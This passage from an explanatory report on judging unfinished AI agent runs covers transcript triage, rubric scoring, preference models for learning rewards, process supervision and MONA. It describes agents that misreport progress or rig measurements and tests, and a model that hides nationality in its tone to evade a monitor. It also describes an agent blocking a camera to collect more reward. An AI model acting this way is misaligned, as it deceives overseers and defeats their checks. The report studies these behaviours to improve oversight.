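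Repeating the prose version with more seeds would not have revealed that problem, so an overseer needs to vary the wording as well. Stability can also be a bad sign, because a simulation that gives nearly the same answer every time may have left out much of what makes people differ. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), groups of simulated players varied less than groups of people did.

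### Realism over a simulated month

Few simulated societies have real counterparts that researchers can follow for the same length of time. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) used one such counterpart, Voat, a discussion site similar to Reddit. The researchers ran 30 independent simulations of its technology forum, each lasting 30 simulated days, and compared them with 30 separate 30-day periods from the real forum. The simulated users used the language model Dolphin Mistral 24B to generate their behaviour and kept no memory between actions.

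The 99% confidence intervals for the simulations and the real forum overlapped on the number of users, the number active each day and the number of new discussions, so the data don't clearly separate the two on these measures, though they could still differ. The topics matched almost completely. However, the simulated users wrote more comments, in longer threads. Average toxicity was also higher, with opening posts much more hostile than real ones but comments less hostile.

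Whether this forum is realistic enough depends on the claim. The match gives some support to an estimate of how many users a forum will attract, but not to a test of a rule against hostile replies, because the simulation gets the split of hostility between posts and replies wrong.

A match over one month also doesn't guarantee a match over the next. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played people with assigned traits, and observers (also language models) found that the traits became less visible over long conversations. The models' descriptions of themselves stayed stable, so an overseer who only interviewed the simulated people would have missed the change. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) proposes that long simulations deteriorate in phases. Agents at first follow their instructions closely, then drift as they rely on retrieved memories, and finally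 lose their distinct characters as they summarise their own summaries. If this hypothesis is right, an overseer who looks a fifth of the way through may see only the first phase.

### From the claim to a readable record

A review starts before the run does, when the overseer writes down the claim she wants to judge and the criteria she will use. If she chooses the criteria after seeing the results, she can pick ones that favour the decision she already prefers. A reviewer can check a claim such as "The agent has at least one change that cuts training time, and the measurements would convince another engineer", but "The run is going well" is too vague. The amount of evidence needed depends on the claim. Ye and colleagues would accept modest checks for a simulation that only suggests ideas, require more for one meant to explain why something happens, and require the most for one that guides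 policy.

She also needs to choose the checkpoints in advance, ideally just after an important result or just before an action that would be hard to undo. Frequent checks catch problems sooner but create more chances to mistake luck for a real gain. In a clinical trial of a drug that does nothing, a single test at the usual 5% threshold gives a false positive 5% of the time. Testing at five evenly spaced points and stopping at the first positive result raises that to about 14%. An overseer who checks the research agent's figures every few hours should therefore require stronger evidence each time before accepting a gain.

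At the checkpoint, the reviewer collects the run's artefacts, meaning its files, raw measurements, spending records and logs. The reviewer can't rely on the agent's progress report alone, because the agent may misreport its progress or leave out something important. The reviewer also needs the logs, because the finished files may not show how the work was done. In one task from *Agents' Last Exam*, an agent had to compare two doctors' annotations of nine chest X-rays. It produced all three required tables, covering every case, but its log showed that it had looked closely at only a few images. For the rest it relied on coordinates and rules of thumb, and it scored 0.333.

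The log is usually far too long for an expert to read in full. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations by Analysing Transcripts* covers 6,390 transcripts of test runs, many of them dozens of pages long. *From Scores to Process Evidence*, a 2026 ICML keynote abstract, describes a method for condensing such transcripts called Automated Information Triage. Experts first specify the claim, the success criteria, the milestones, the artefacts to examine and the rubric. Software then scans the transcript and analyses the artefacts, and a language model adds its assessments. The reviewer receives a short account of the run, its key decision points and signs of how the work is going, with links to the evidence in the original record.

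For the research agent, the result might be two pages covering 20 steps. The pages would show when the agent chose its second change and how many times it repeated the measurement at step 17, with a link to each figure.

The main risk of this reduction is that the reviewer may miss serious faults because the software doesn't show them to her. If the software has an independent 80% chance of catching each serious fault, it will show her both faults in a run with two only 64% of the time. The keynote abstract lists other open questions, including whether reviewers interpret the signals correctly, whether the signals carry over to new tasks, and where help for a reviewer turns into automated judgement. For example, if a summary calls step 17 "careful repeated measurement", the software has already judged that step for her.

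Reviewers can test the software before relying on it. A joint paper from NIST, the US standards institute, and the UK AI Security Institute treats building such a tool as a repeated cycle of design and validation. Reviewers can plant known errors, as in *E2SIM*, and count how many the tool finds. They can also read a few random steps that it did not flag. When Sun and colleagues had a language model explain failed runs, they required it to cite a specific file and field for every claim and to separate confirmed errors from suspected ones. To save money, they also kept it from reading the full transcript, so it could miss faults that appeared only there.

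### Scoring with gates and expert rubrics

*Agents' Last Exam* most often combines scores by a method called gate-and-score. A gate is a condition that the work must meet to receive any credit. If it passes, a second measure determines how much credit it gets. In one task, an agent plans how a machine will cut a metal part. If the cutting tool would collide with something, the score is 0. Otherwise,

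score = 0.70 × (share of the surface within 0.3 mm of the target) + 0.30 × (share within 2 mm).

A part with 60% of its surface within 0.3 mm and 90% within 2 mm scores 0.42 + 0.27 = 0.69. The same part scores 0 if there is a collision. This gate stops an agent from making up for a dangerous fault with good work elsewhere, which an ordinary average would allow.

The benchmark has 1,490 task instances. Program code scores 93.2% of its published task workflows, and language models score the rest, mostly by answering narrow yes-or-no questions. In the June 2026 results, Codex with GPT-5.5 had the highest overall full-pass rate, at 24.0%. On the 67 easiest tasks, it averaged 64.7 points out of 100 but fully passed only 38.1% of them. On the 38 hardest, it averaged 11.2 points and fully passed none. An agent can therefore earn a good deal of partial credit without finishing the task.

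Many of these gates would be useless at step 20. One music task gives 0 to any submission without a PDF of the finished score, so every run would fail until the agent exported the file near the end. For an unfinished run, the overseer has to separate conditions that apply throughout, such as "no access to other people's computers", from those that apply only at the end. She can give 0 on *DRACO*'s scale to anything that isn't due yet and keep −1 for real failures.

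Enterprise work often has no single correct result that a program could check. For such work, Gupta and Chandwani asked experienced engineers to write rubrics for each stage of a job. Turning a design into a website had four stages: inspecting the design, extracting its colours and styles, structuring the components, and checking the build. Each stage received a score from 1 to 5, which the engineers tied to events a reviewer can find in the log, such as the agent recording the styles before building the components.

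Three language models applied the rubrics to 92 runs. Gupta and Chandwani measured their agreement by Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

in a version that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. If two judges agree 80% of the time and chance alone would give 50%, κ is 0.6. The three models reached an average of 0.60 with the experts' rubrics and 0.46 with rubrics that a language model had written. The expert version also had four rubrics instead of eight, so better wording may not explain the whole difference.

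Models can agree with each other and still be wrong. On individual runs, κ between the models and a human expert was only 0.08 for the finished websites and 0.06 for the process. But the models and the expert agreed that two of the three agents were better than the third, so the scores may be good enough to compare agents but not to decide what to do with one run. Agreement can be much higher on tasks with clearer results. In *AgencyBench* (2026), where scripts helped to score the deliverables, human and model judges reached a κ of 0.93 on 50 tasks.

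*Agents' Last Exam* and *LH-Bench* both grade finished runs, and neither tests whether a partial score predicts how a run will end. The closest evidence comes from the 3.8% of runs in *Agents' Last Exam* that reached a five-hour limit. Graders scored what those agents had produced by then, and the runs averaged 20.7 points, against 33.2 for the others. Timeouts were more common on the hardest tasks, but the gap also appeared within each level of difficulty. Nobody let these runs continue, so there are no final results to compare with their partial scores.

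### Two reviewers at hour 8

Suppose two reviewers assess the research agent at hour 8. They have agreed to stop the run only if the agent fails either of two gates: it must have stayed on the machines it may use, and it must not have destroyed anything it can't restore. The agent passes both, so they score the six criteria from −1 to +1, multiply each score by a weight they chose before the run, and add the results. They let the run continue if the total is positive and correct it if the total is negative.

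The reviewers agree on every score. The agent has reproduced the standard method and tested two changes, as planned, so it gets +1 for milestones. It gets −1 for soundness because it repeated a measurement at step 17 until the number looked good. Nobody can yet tell whether the 1% gain is real, and the repeated measurements haven't helped, so it also gets −1 for uncertainty. It has made no errors that would test its ability to recover. It works on a separate copy of the code and has kept to its task.

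| Criterion | Score | Reviewer A's weight | Reviewer B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestones reached | +1 | 30 | 10 |
| Soundness of reasoning and evidence | −1 | 20 | 40 |
| Errors found and corrected | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Uncertainty shrinking | −1 | 10 | 25 |
| Reversibility and open options | +1 | 15 | 5 |
| Staying within the task | +1 | 15 | 10 |
| **Weighted total** | | **+30** | **−40** |

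Reviewer A lets the agent continue because she thinks a doubtful measurement will be resolved without intervention if the run is on schedule and can still change direction. Reviewer B has seen many small gains disappear, so he orders the agent to measure the change again before doing anything else, with the number of repetitions fixed in advance.

Reviewer B's decision looks better here because the check is cheap. As in the earlier example, it takes four hours and costs $1,000, and there is a 60% chance that the gain is noise. The check pays for itself if it saves more than about $1,700 ($1,000 / 0.6) of wasted work when the gain is noise. An agent with $8,000 left to spend could easily waste more than that by building on a false result. If the check took 24 hours, Reviewer A would have a much stronger case.

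Neither total is a probability of success, so the reviewers can't compare +30 or −40 with the 20% threshold for finishing the run. To find out whose weights predict better, a developer would have to score many runs at step 20 and then let all of them finish, including those that a reviewer wanted to stop or correct.

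## What people express when they compare unfinished runs

Scoring a run on a numerical scale is hard, and two careful reviewers can give the same work +30 and −40. It is often easier to say which of two unfinished runs is better, and developers can train an agent on these choices. But to learn from a choice, they have to assume what the reviewer was comparing. She may have judged only what happened in the part she saw, or also where each run was heading.

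At hour 8 of the research run, the outcome the overseer cares about is still months away. If she prefers one agent's first 20 steps to another's, she is mostly predicting which one will lead to a better outcome. The usual method of learning from such choices doesn't account for these predictions.

### Fitting a reward to choices between clips

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to train agents on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't easily write a formula for it. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots or Atari games. They chose the better clip, called the two equally good, or said they couldn't compare them. The researchers fitted a neural network that gave each step a reward, so that the rewards explained the choices. The agent learned to maximise this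 reward, and the contractors then compared clips of its new behaviour.

Let R₁ and R₂ be the total rewards of the steps in two clips. The method assumes that

P(choosing clip 1) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂)).

If the totals are equal, the person chooses clip 1 half the time. If clip 1 leads by 1 point, she chooses it 73% of the time, and if it leads by 3 points, 95%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. Because people sometimes make mistakes even on easy pairs, Christiano and colleagues also assumed that 10% of answers were random, which limited the probability of choosing either clip to 95%.

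The method needed little human time. Contractors compared an average pair in 3 to 5 seconds, so the 700 comparisons used for each simulated robot task took less than an hour. About an hour of feedback was also enough to teach an agent to do a backflip, which has no obvious reward formula.

R₁ and R₂ include only the rewards inside each clip. Researchers call this sum the *partial return*. It does not account for the states in which a clip begins and ends, although the two clips usually begin in different states.

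### Three ways to judge the same clips

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge clips by their *regret*, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best that was possible from where it began. Let V be the value of a state, assuming the best possible behaviour from there on. If chance plays no part in the task,

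regret = V(start) − (reward in the clip + V(end)).

Regret is zero if every action was the best available and positive otherwise. The person tends to choose the clip with less regret, and the same logistic formula gives the probability of that choice.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, proposed the *bootstrapped return* instead:

bootstrapped return = reward in the clip + V(end).

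Here V(end) is what the person believes the final state is worth, whether or not she is right.

An example from Knox and colleagues, with numbers added, shows how the three measures differ. In clip A, a car starts in safety, at a value of 0, and speeds towards a brick wall. Its reward is 0 because it hasn't hit anything yet. But the clip ends at a value of −50, because the car is about to crash and lose 50 points. In clip B, the car starts too close to the wall to avoid scraping it and losing 1 point, so the starting value is −1. The car scrapes the wall, for a reward of −1, and ends in safety at a value of 0.

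| Measure | Clip A | Clip B | More likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | −1 | A (73%) |
| Regret | 0 − (0 − 50) = 50 | −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0 | B (almost 100%) |
| Bootstrapped return | 0 − 50 = −50 | −1 + 0 = −1 | B (almost 100%) |

Someone who judges by partial return chooses clip A, because the scrape happens during clip B and the crash happens after clip A ends. Knox and colleagues suspect that most readers would choose clip B.

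Regret and bootstrapped return can also disagree. Suppose clip C begins when the crash is already unavoidable and ends after it, with a starting value of −50, a reward of −50 and a final value of 0. The driver did nothing wrong, so the clip's regret is 0, like clip B's, but its bootstrapped return is −50, like clip A's. Regret is therefore closer to what an overseer needs when deciding which behaviour to reward. To decide which run to keep, she needs V(end), and regret may mislead her because a run that handles a hopeless position well has low regret.

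A reviewer's beliefs can also change her choice. If she wrongly thinks the car in clip A can still brake in time, she might put the clip's final value at 0. Judging by bootstrapped return, she would then choose A 73% of the time, the same as if she had ignored the future. We can't tell from her choice between these two clips whether she forgot to consider the future or predicted it wrongly.

### Judging decisions and judging luck

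When chance plays a part, a good decision can turn out badly. Knox and colleagues therefore define regret more generally by comparing each action with the best one available, on average:

regret = the sum over all steps of [V(state) − Q(state, action)],

where Q is the average outcome of taking that action and then behaving as well as possible. If a $10 lottery ticket has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $5,000, it is worth $5 on average. Buying it has a regret of $5 whether it wins or loses, while the partial return of a winning ticket is $4,990. An overseer faces the same distinction with the repeated measurement at step 17 of the research run. She may like the number and still disapprove of how the agent got it.

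When people choose between clips by outcome alone, a developer may also be unable to tell which action they want the agent to take. In another example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action earns 0, and a risky one is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10. The risky action is better on average only if the prize is more than 10. But someone who always picks the clip with the higher reward will rank a win above the safe action and the safe action above a loss, whether the prize is 9 or 11. Someone who judges the decision would prefer both risky clips to the safe one when the prize is 11, and the safe one to both when it is 9.

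Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of choices based on regret always identifies the best behaviour, while choices based on partial return sometimes fail to. Human inconsistency makes this difference smaller. People choose a much better clip more reliably than a slightly better one, so a developer can use how often they choose each clip to estimate how large the rewards are.

### Which measure fits real choices

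To test the measures on people, Knox and colleagues taught participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk to drive a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. Each move cost a dollar or two, minus the value of any coin on the square. The trip ended when the van reached its destination, which earned $50, or hit a sheep, which lost $50. The researchers taught participants these amounts so that the partial return and regret of every clip could be calculated. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task or preferred to hit the sheep, the researchers had 1,812 choices by 50 people.

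Each measure's loss depends on how much probability it gave to the choices people made, and a lower loss is better. Assigning 50% to every choice gives a loss of 0.69. Partial return had a loss of 0.62 and regret 0.57, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 54% and 57%. Regret fitted better, but neither measure predicted individual choices well. This is partly because participants could call two clips the same, and no measure can have a loss below 0.69 on those answers.

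A second analysis gives clearer evidence that people look beyond the rewards in a clip. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to choose the clip in which the van's position improved more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

The measure also affected how well an agent learned to drive. With small sets of comparisons, regret led to near-optimal driving more often than partial return did. With large sets, both always succeeded, but the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help partial return, which had produced worse driving than random moves without it.

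The van's moves involved no chance, so the study can't show whether people were judging decisions or outcomes. The participants also knew the rules, whereas an overseer of a research agent has to guess how promising an idea is. The section on human forecasts discusses how accurate such guesses are.

### Changing how people judge

A developer who can't find a formula that fits people could try to make people fit the formula. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways of doing this, mostly with the same delivery game. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the family of methods that grew out of work like Christiano's.)

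The researchers first displayed the partial return or the regret beside each clip, without telling participants to use it. The partial-return group had 39 people, the regret group 43 and a control group 42. Both displays shifted choices significantly towards the measure shown. In practice, a developer couldn't calculate the partial return or the regret, because both depend on the reward that the comparisons are supposed to reveal.

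The second approach was to teach people to calculate one of the measures, with ten people in each group. This also worked for both measures when participants stayed with the same game. When they moved to a new game with a spaceship and different rewards, only the partial-return training carried over. The regret group reported more trouble concentrating, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret had tired them out. The regret group also had less room to improve, because untrained people's preferences already matched regret more closely than the partial-return group's preferences matched partial return.

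The easiest approach was to change the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people slightly but significantly towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect in the original game. The researchers then added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so that a good decision could have a bad result. In this version they asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that people would judge each clip by its results and the position it led to, but the only significant shift was towards judging the quality of the decisions.

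These groups had nine or ten people each, and the statistical tests compared individual choices, which are not independent when one person makes 50 of them. The smaller effects may not hold up.

Choices that fit the formula better also didn't always produce better reward functions. People trained in partial return made choices that produced worse reward functions than the control group's, probably because partial return can't always identify the best behaviour. But the regret training improved the learned rewards in the spaceship game, although it hadn't measurably changed how people chose. A developer should therefore test a question by the behaviour an AI learns from the answers, as well as by how people answer it.

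### When a forecast passes for a reward

Developers often use the partial-return formula even though people's choices include forecasts. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) works out what happens if the choices reflect regret. The formula still fits, because regret is also a sum over steps. But fitting it gives each step the action's *advantage*, Q − V, which measures how much worse the action is than the best one available. The best action has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative one.

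The mistake is harmless if the highest learned number in every state is exactly 0. An agent can then earn at most 0 in total from any state, and only by taking the best action every time. Learning may even be faster. In the car example, the agent loses 50 points when it drives at the wall, so it doesn't have to wait for the crash and then work out which action caused it.

In practice, the learned numbers contain errors, and their overall level is arbitrary. Adding 0.1 to every step raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so people's choices between them can't show whether the 0.1 belongs there. But the 0.1 can still change what the agent does. If every sensible step earns 0.1, the research agent scores higher by repeating sensible measurements than by submitting its work. If every step loses 0.1 and nothing offsets the loss, the agent should finish as soon as it can,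 even with the work half done.

Knox and colleagues describe this bias in terms of loops, sequences of actions that return to the same state. If some loop has a positive total, the agent can collect unlimited reward by repeating it and never finishing. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to finish, even when the person wanted it to carry on. They tested this in 1,080 trials on small grids with simulated choices, comparing an agent that treated the learned numbers as rewards with one that took the highest-rated action in each state. The two performed differently in 75 trials, and the loop totals correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them.

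One remedy is to extend the clips that people compare past the end of the task with imaginary steps, each with a reward of 0. This gives the numbers a fixed reference point, and it moved the highest number in each state closer to 0, though not all the way. The other remedy is to skip the rewards and take the action with the highest advantage. The next section discusses a similar method, foresight approval, in which an overseer rewards each step by her own estimate of its future worth.

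Chat models may have benefited from this by accident. Developers usually collect choices between single responses and train the model as if the conversation ended after each one. Knox and colleagues point out that this training looks like a mistake if the learned numbers are rewards but makes sense if they are advantages, because an advantage already accounts for the rest of the conversation.

Mistaking bootstrapped returns for rewards can do more damage. Suppose people compare clips of a single step, and an agent is one step away from finishing work worth 10 points. If the agent waits for a step, the bootstrapped return is 10 because it can still finish the work. If a developer treats that number as a reward, the agent can earn 200 points by waiting for 20 steps and only 10 by finishing. If the developer treats regret as the reward instead, waiting earns nothing because the value of the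 state hasn't changed. Marklund and Van Roy show that this kind of misreading can lead a developer to rank two actions in the wrong order even when the person's forecasts are correct.

### Separating goals from beliefs

A chess player who cares only about winning will often choose clips in which the opponent loses a queen, because she believes that capturing a queen helps her win. A developer who infers from these choices that capturing queens should be rewarded in itself is treating her belief about how to win as if it were her goal.

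Marklund and Van Roy try to separate what a person wants from what she believes will follow by fitting two functions to her choices between clips. A reward r for each step represents what she wants, and a value V for the final state represents what she believes. The two functions can be distinguished because r counts at every step and V counts only at the end. If two clips end in the same state, V cancels out, and the choice depends only on the rewards along the way.

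An overseer could use the same idea at hour 8 by comparing two agents with the same code and the same measured gain. Suppose one spent $1,500, and the other spent $2,000 and used a machine without permission. She has the same doubts about whether each gain is real, so her choice shows how much she minds the extra cost and the unauthorized use of the machine.

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5-by-5 grid. One knew the walls were solid. The other believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, so she thought every corner was close to the goal. They made different choices, but the method recovered the same reward from both.

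It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error for 25 squares to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. If an overseer took five minutes to compare two research runs, that many comparisons would take her 1,250 hours. Learning was slower when forecasts had more influence on the choices, and they have a great deal of influence early in a long run. Comparing only clips with the same final state made learning faster.

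Marklund and Van Roy also prove that the method recovers a person's goals under two assumptions. The first is that some reward function describes her preferences over entire futures. The second is that she prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following the first clip to the one she imagines following the second. Each clip's effects must eventually fade in the future she imagines.

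The last condition is restrictive because some of the most important differences between runs are permanent. If one run destroys a unique set of data and another preserves it, the difference may grow for as long as anyone would have used the data, and no finite V(end) can represent a difference that grows forever. Marklund and Van Roy extend their result to some preferences that break the second assumption by adding fictitious states to the model, but this doesn't solve the problem of lasting effects. The method also assumes that the overseer sees the true state of the run. If she sees only a flattering report, an agent trained on her choices may learn to produce flattering reports.

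Even when the separation works, the fitted V shows only what the overseer believes. Her choices contain no evidence about whether she is right. V also combines her beliefs about the world with her beliefs about the agent. If she gives the research run a low value at step 20, she may think the idea is bad or that the agent is too careless to test it properly, and those problems need different corrections. The method also recovers rewards only relative to the long-run average she expects. This doesn't matter for a process that never ends, but it can matter for a run that could finish early, for the same reason that the extra 0.1 per step matters.

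The separation fails if the overseer judges decisions by regret and has false beliefs about their effects. Marklund and Van Roy give the example of someone who wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right of a grid. She wrongly believes that the robot can get there by leaving on the left, so she sees a move to the left as a good decision. A developer who knows that the left wall is solid, and assumes that she knows it too, will conclude that she wants the robot to walk into the wall. The table shows when, according to Marklund and Van Roy, a developer who knows how the world really works could learn a person's goals from unlimited choices.

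| How the person chooses | Developer fits partial return | Developer fits regret | Developer fits bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| By partial return | yes | not always | yes |
| By regret, with true beliefs | yes | yes | yes |
| By regret, with false beliefs | no | no | no |
| By bootstrapped return | not always | not always | yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest formula to fit, but it does not help with an overseer whose judgments of decisions rest on false beliefs. The delivery study can't show how common such overseers are, because its participants knew the rules. A developer could ask people to judge the state a run has reached instead of how well the agent decided, but the question that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wrote for that purpose moved people towards judging decisions.

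## Approving steps by foresight, and showing reviewers a simulated continuation

An overseer can score each step of a run instead of comparing stretches of it, then train the agent on the scores. Researchers call this *process supervision*, as opposed to *outcome supervision*, in which the overseer scores only the final result.

*The spectrum* (2022), from the research organisation Ought, made an early case for process supervision. Ought wanted AI to help with forecasting, policy and research, where outcomes can take years to appear or never do. People already trust some plans without having seen similar ones succeed. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the steps of its deployment. Ought suggested similarly training an AI business adviser to imitate actions that a supervisor thinks are good before seeing their results.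 It also argued that an AI has no reason to game an outcome measure that nobody uses in its training.

Ought acknowledged that past experience counted against its approach, since systems trained end to end on results had replaced more structured ones in vision and language. A reader of Ought's post on the forum LessWrong objected that human supervision is scarce and might be better used to specify the outcome more carefully.

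### Steps that are correct and steps that help

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, tested both kinds of supervision on grade-school mathematics. A model that learned only from whether its final answers were right got 23.5% of the answers wrong. One that learned to imitate people's written solutions did about as well, at 22.3%. The reasoning differed more. Among problems with a correct final answer, the outcome-trained model had made a mistake along the way in 19.8%, against 11.4% for the other model. (The human raters disagreed often enough that these last two figures are rough.)

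Lightman and colleagues followed in 2023 with a larger effort in which people checked every reasoning step in a model's solutions. They used these judgments to train a verifier, a second model that picks out good solutions. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), this verifier improved performance by about 8% over one trained on final answers.

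A developer who scores steps has to decide what the score means. Uesato and colleagues trained two kinds of reward model to supply the scores. One predicted whether the steps so far were correct, and the other predicted whether the solution would end in the right answer, which is an estimate of the value of the state. In school mathematics the two are hard to tell apart, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. The model trained on final answers agreed more closely with human labels for steps than with the final-answer labels it had learned from.

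In longer work, a step can be reasonable without making success more likely. The labelling rules in *VersaPRM* (2025), which covers reasoning in several subjects, allow a step to be "good" even if it ultimately leads in the wrong direction, as long as it was a logical thing to try. A correct step can also add nothing, as when the research agent accurately restates its instructions at step 21 and gets no closer to a faster training method. But a careless guess about which change to try next may happen to be right and double the agent's chance of success.

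*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of an agent's actions is often not clear-cut, and developers have to estimate it from what eventually happens. If an overseer scores only correctness, the agent will work carefully, but perhaps on the wrong thing. Scoring only the chance of success may produce an agent that cuts corners whenever that works.

### Finishing the run eight times

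The most direct way to estimate how promising a state is would be to run an ensemble of K completions from it and count the successes. If the true chance of success is p, the standard error of the estimate is

√(p(1 − p) / K).

With p at 50% and K at 8, the standard error is 0.18, so four successes in eight attempts are compatible with a true chance of success anywhere from about 15% to 85%. For the research agent at hour 8, the eight completions would take 8 × 32 = 256 hours of agent time and cost $64,000, more than six times the budget of the original run.

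That estimates the value of one state. To measure what a single step contributed, the overseer needs the values before and after it, and the standard error of the difference is 0.25. Suppose step 20 raised the chance of success from 50% to 55%, which would be a very good step in a run of 100. She would need about 800 completions from the state before it and 800 from the state after it for the gain to be twice its standard error, which would cost nearly $13 million in total. Even eight completions after every step of the run would cost almost $4 million.

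The method is practical for mathematics problems, where a completion takes seconds. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes how Math-Shepherd replaced human labels with the results of sampled completions and how OmegaPRM used tree search to scale this up. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) argues that estimates from sampled completions are unreliable for agents and become infeasible in complex, long tasks.

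Another problem is that the completions show only how well this agent would do from step 20, so a brilliant step that the agent can't exploit looks worthless. They also end when the run ends, long before the outcome that matters occurs.

Scoring a step by its result can penalize an agent for sensibly testing an idea that turns out to be a dead end. Suppose the agent has a 40% chance of success and tests an idea that has a 25% chance of working. If the idea works, the chance of success rises to 70%, and if it doesn't, the chance falls to 30%. The test was reasonable, but three times out of four it leaves the agent with a lower chance of success. Luck would average out over many different tasks, but repeating the test within this run doesn't help, because an idea that failed once will fail every time. An overseer who scores the decision before seeing the result can give the agent credit for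 running the test.

### Cheaper scores for long agent tasks

Developers have looked for ways to score steps without repeatedly finishing the run. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, a single reward at the end gives less and noisier information about each step as runs get longer. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) uses a reward model to score each action several times independently, based on the action and the state that follows it, and adds the average to the reward for the outcome. If a successful run earns 1 and step scores range from −1 to 1, the research agent's honest test at step 12 could earn a total of 2, while the repeated measurement at step 17 of the same run could earn 0. *OpenClaw-RL* builds on RLAnything, an earlier system that it says consistently beat outcome-only training on text games, coding and operating graphical interfaces.

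*AttnSR* (2026) uses a language model's attention weights, which record how strongly each part of its output drew on earlier text. The method follows these weights backwards from the final response to find the steps that mattered most, then rewards those steps if the run ended better than a running average and penalises them if it ended worse. It needs no separate reward model or extra runs. On ScienceWorld, a text game of simple science experiments, it improved results at every stage of training the researchers measured, with 29.9% fewer interactions with the game. But the final response may draw heavily on a bad step. If the research agent's report rests on the flattering measurement from step 17 and scores well, the method would strengthen the habit that produced that measurement.

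Using a learned reward model to judge steps creates a further risk, because the agent trains against it. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that agents can learn to exploit a reward model's systematic errors without reasoning any better. An overseer can correct the reward model only for the exploits she notices.

### What MONA changes in training

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposed a training method for that case, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone.

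In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action that maximises

reward now + expected sum of all later rewards.

With MONA, it maximises

reward now + overseer's approval of the action.

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much an action improves the prospects for the rest of the run. The optimisation is short-sighted because later rewards don't count towards earlier actions. The agent can still learn to follow long plans, but only if each step looks worthwhile to the overseer when the agent takes it.

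Suppose that at step 12 the research agent can write an honest timing script or one with a hidden setting that skips part of the training. The overseer doesn't notice the setting and gives either script an approval of 0.5. At step 90, the agent would get a reward of 0.4 for the honest result or 1 for the false one. Ordinary training credits the honest script with 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and the rigged one with 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so over many runs the agent learns to rig the script. With MONA, either script gets 0.5, so the agent gains nothing from the extra work of adding the hidden setting.

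This works even if the overseer doesn't detect the trick. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the present state and the rewards for its present action, while an ordinary agent also has an incentive to control every later state and reward.

The proof doesn't rule out all misbehavior. If the hidden setting already existed, an agent at step 90 could still gain by switching it on, since that takes only one step. The agent also has an incentive to make its current action look better than it is. It might also stumble on a multi-step scheme whose first step happens to win approval, or keep bad habits from earlier training.

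### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments, giving both methods the same rewards. Two of these used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps each.

In the programming environment, the model wrote ten tests for a problem and then code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. For example, one problem asks whether a triangle is isosceles. If every test uses an isosceles triangle, all the tests are correct, and a program that always answers "True" passes them. Ordinary training taught the model to write such easy tests. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

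In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, the right decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time, so the model could score higher by hiding the nationality in the rewritten text.

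The model with ordinary training signalled the applicant's nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but for an English applicant with identical figures it stressed how little money was left over. The monitor detected almost nothing to penalise. When the researchers changed only the nationality, this model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and the same change did not affect its performance.

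The monitor mattered little. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still hid the information in its tone. This is good evidence that training can produce hidden messages between steps, but weaker evidence that monitoring causes them.

The third environment was a grid where an agent had to push one box into a hole for 1 point. A camera ended the task once it detected a box falling in. The agent could collect 2 points by first pushing a box in front of the camera, then pushing both boxes into the hole. Agents that optimised over enough future steps learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent did not.

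The researchers also varied the quality of the approval by adding noise to it. With noisier approval, the agent had to optimise over more steps to do well, but even with a lot of noise, there was some number of steps at which it performed well without blocking the camera. A developer can therefore trade some protection for ability by also counting the rewards of the next few steps.

These environments make cheating easy to find, and two of them are only two steps long. A fourth environment, in which agents bid against each other in auctions, gave inconclusive results because ordinarily trained agents never settled into the collusion that MONA was supposed to prevent. We can't infer from these results how MONA would perform on a run of 100 steps.

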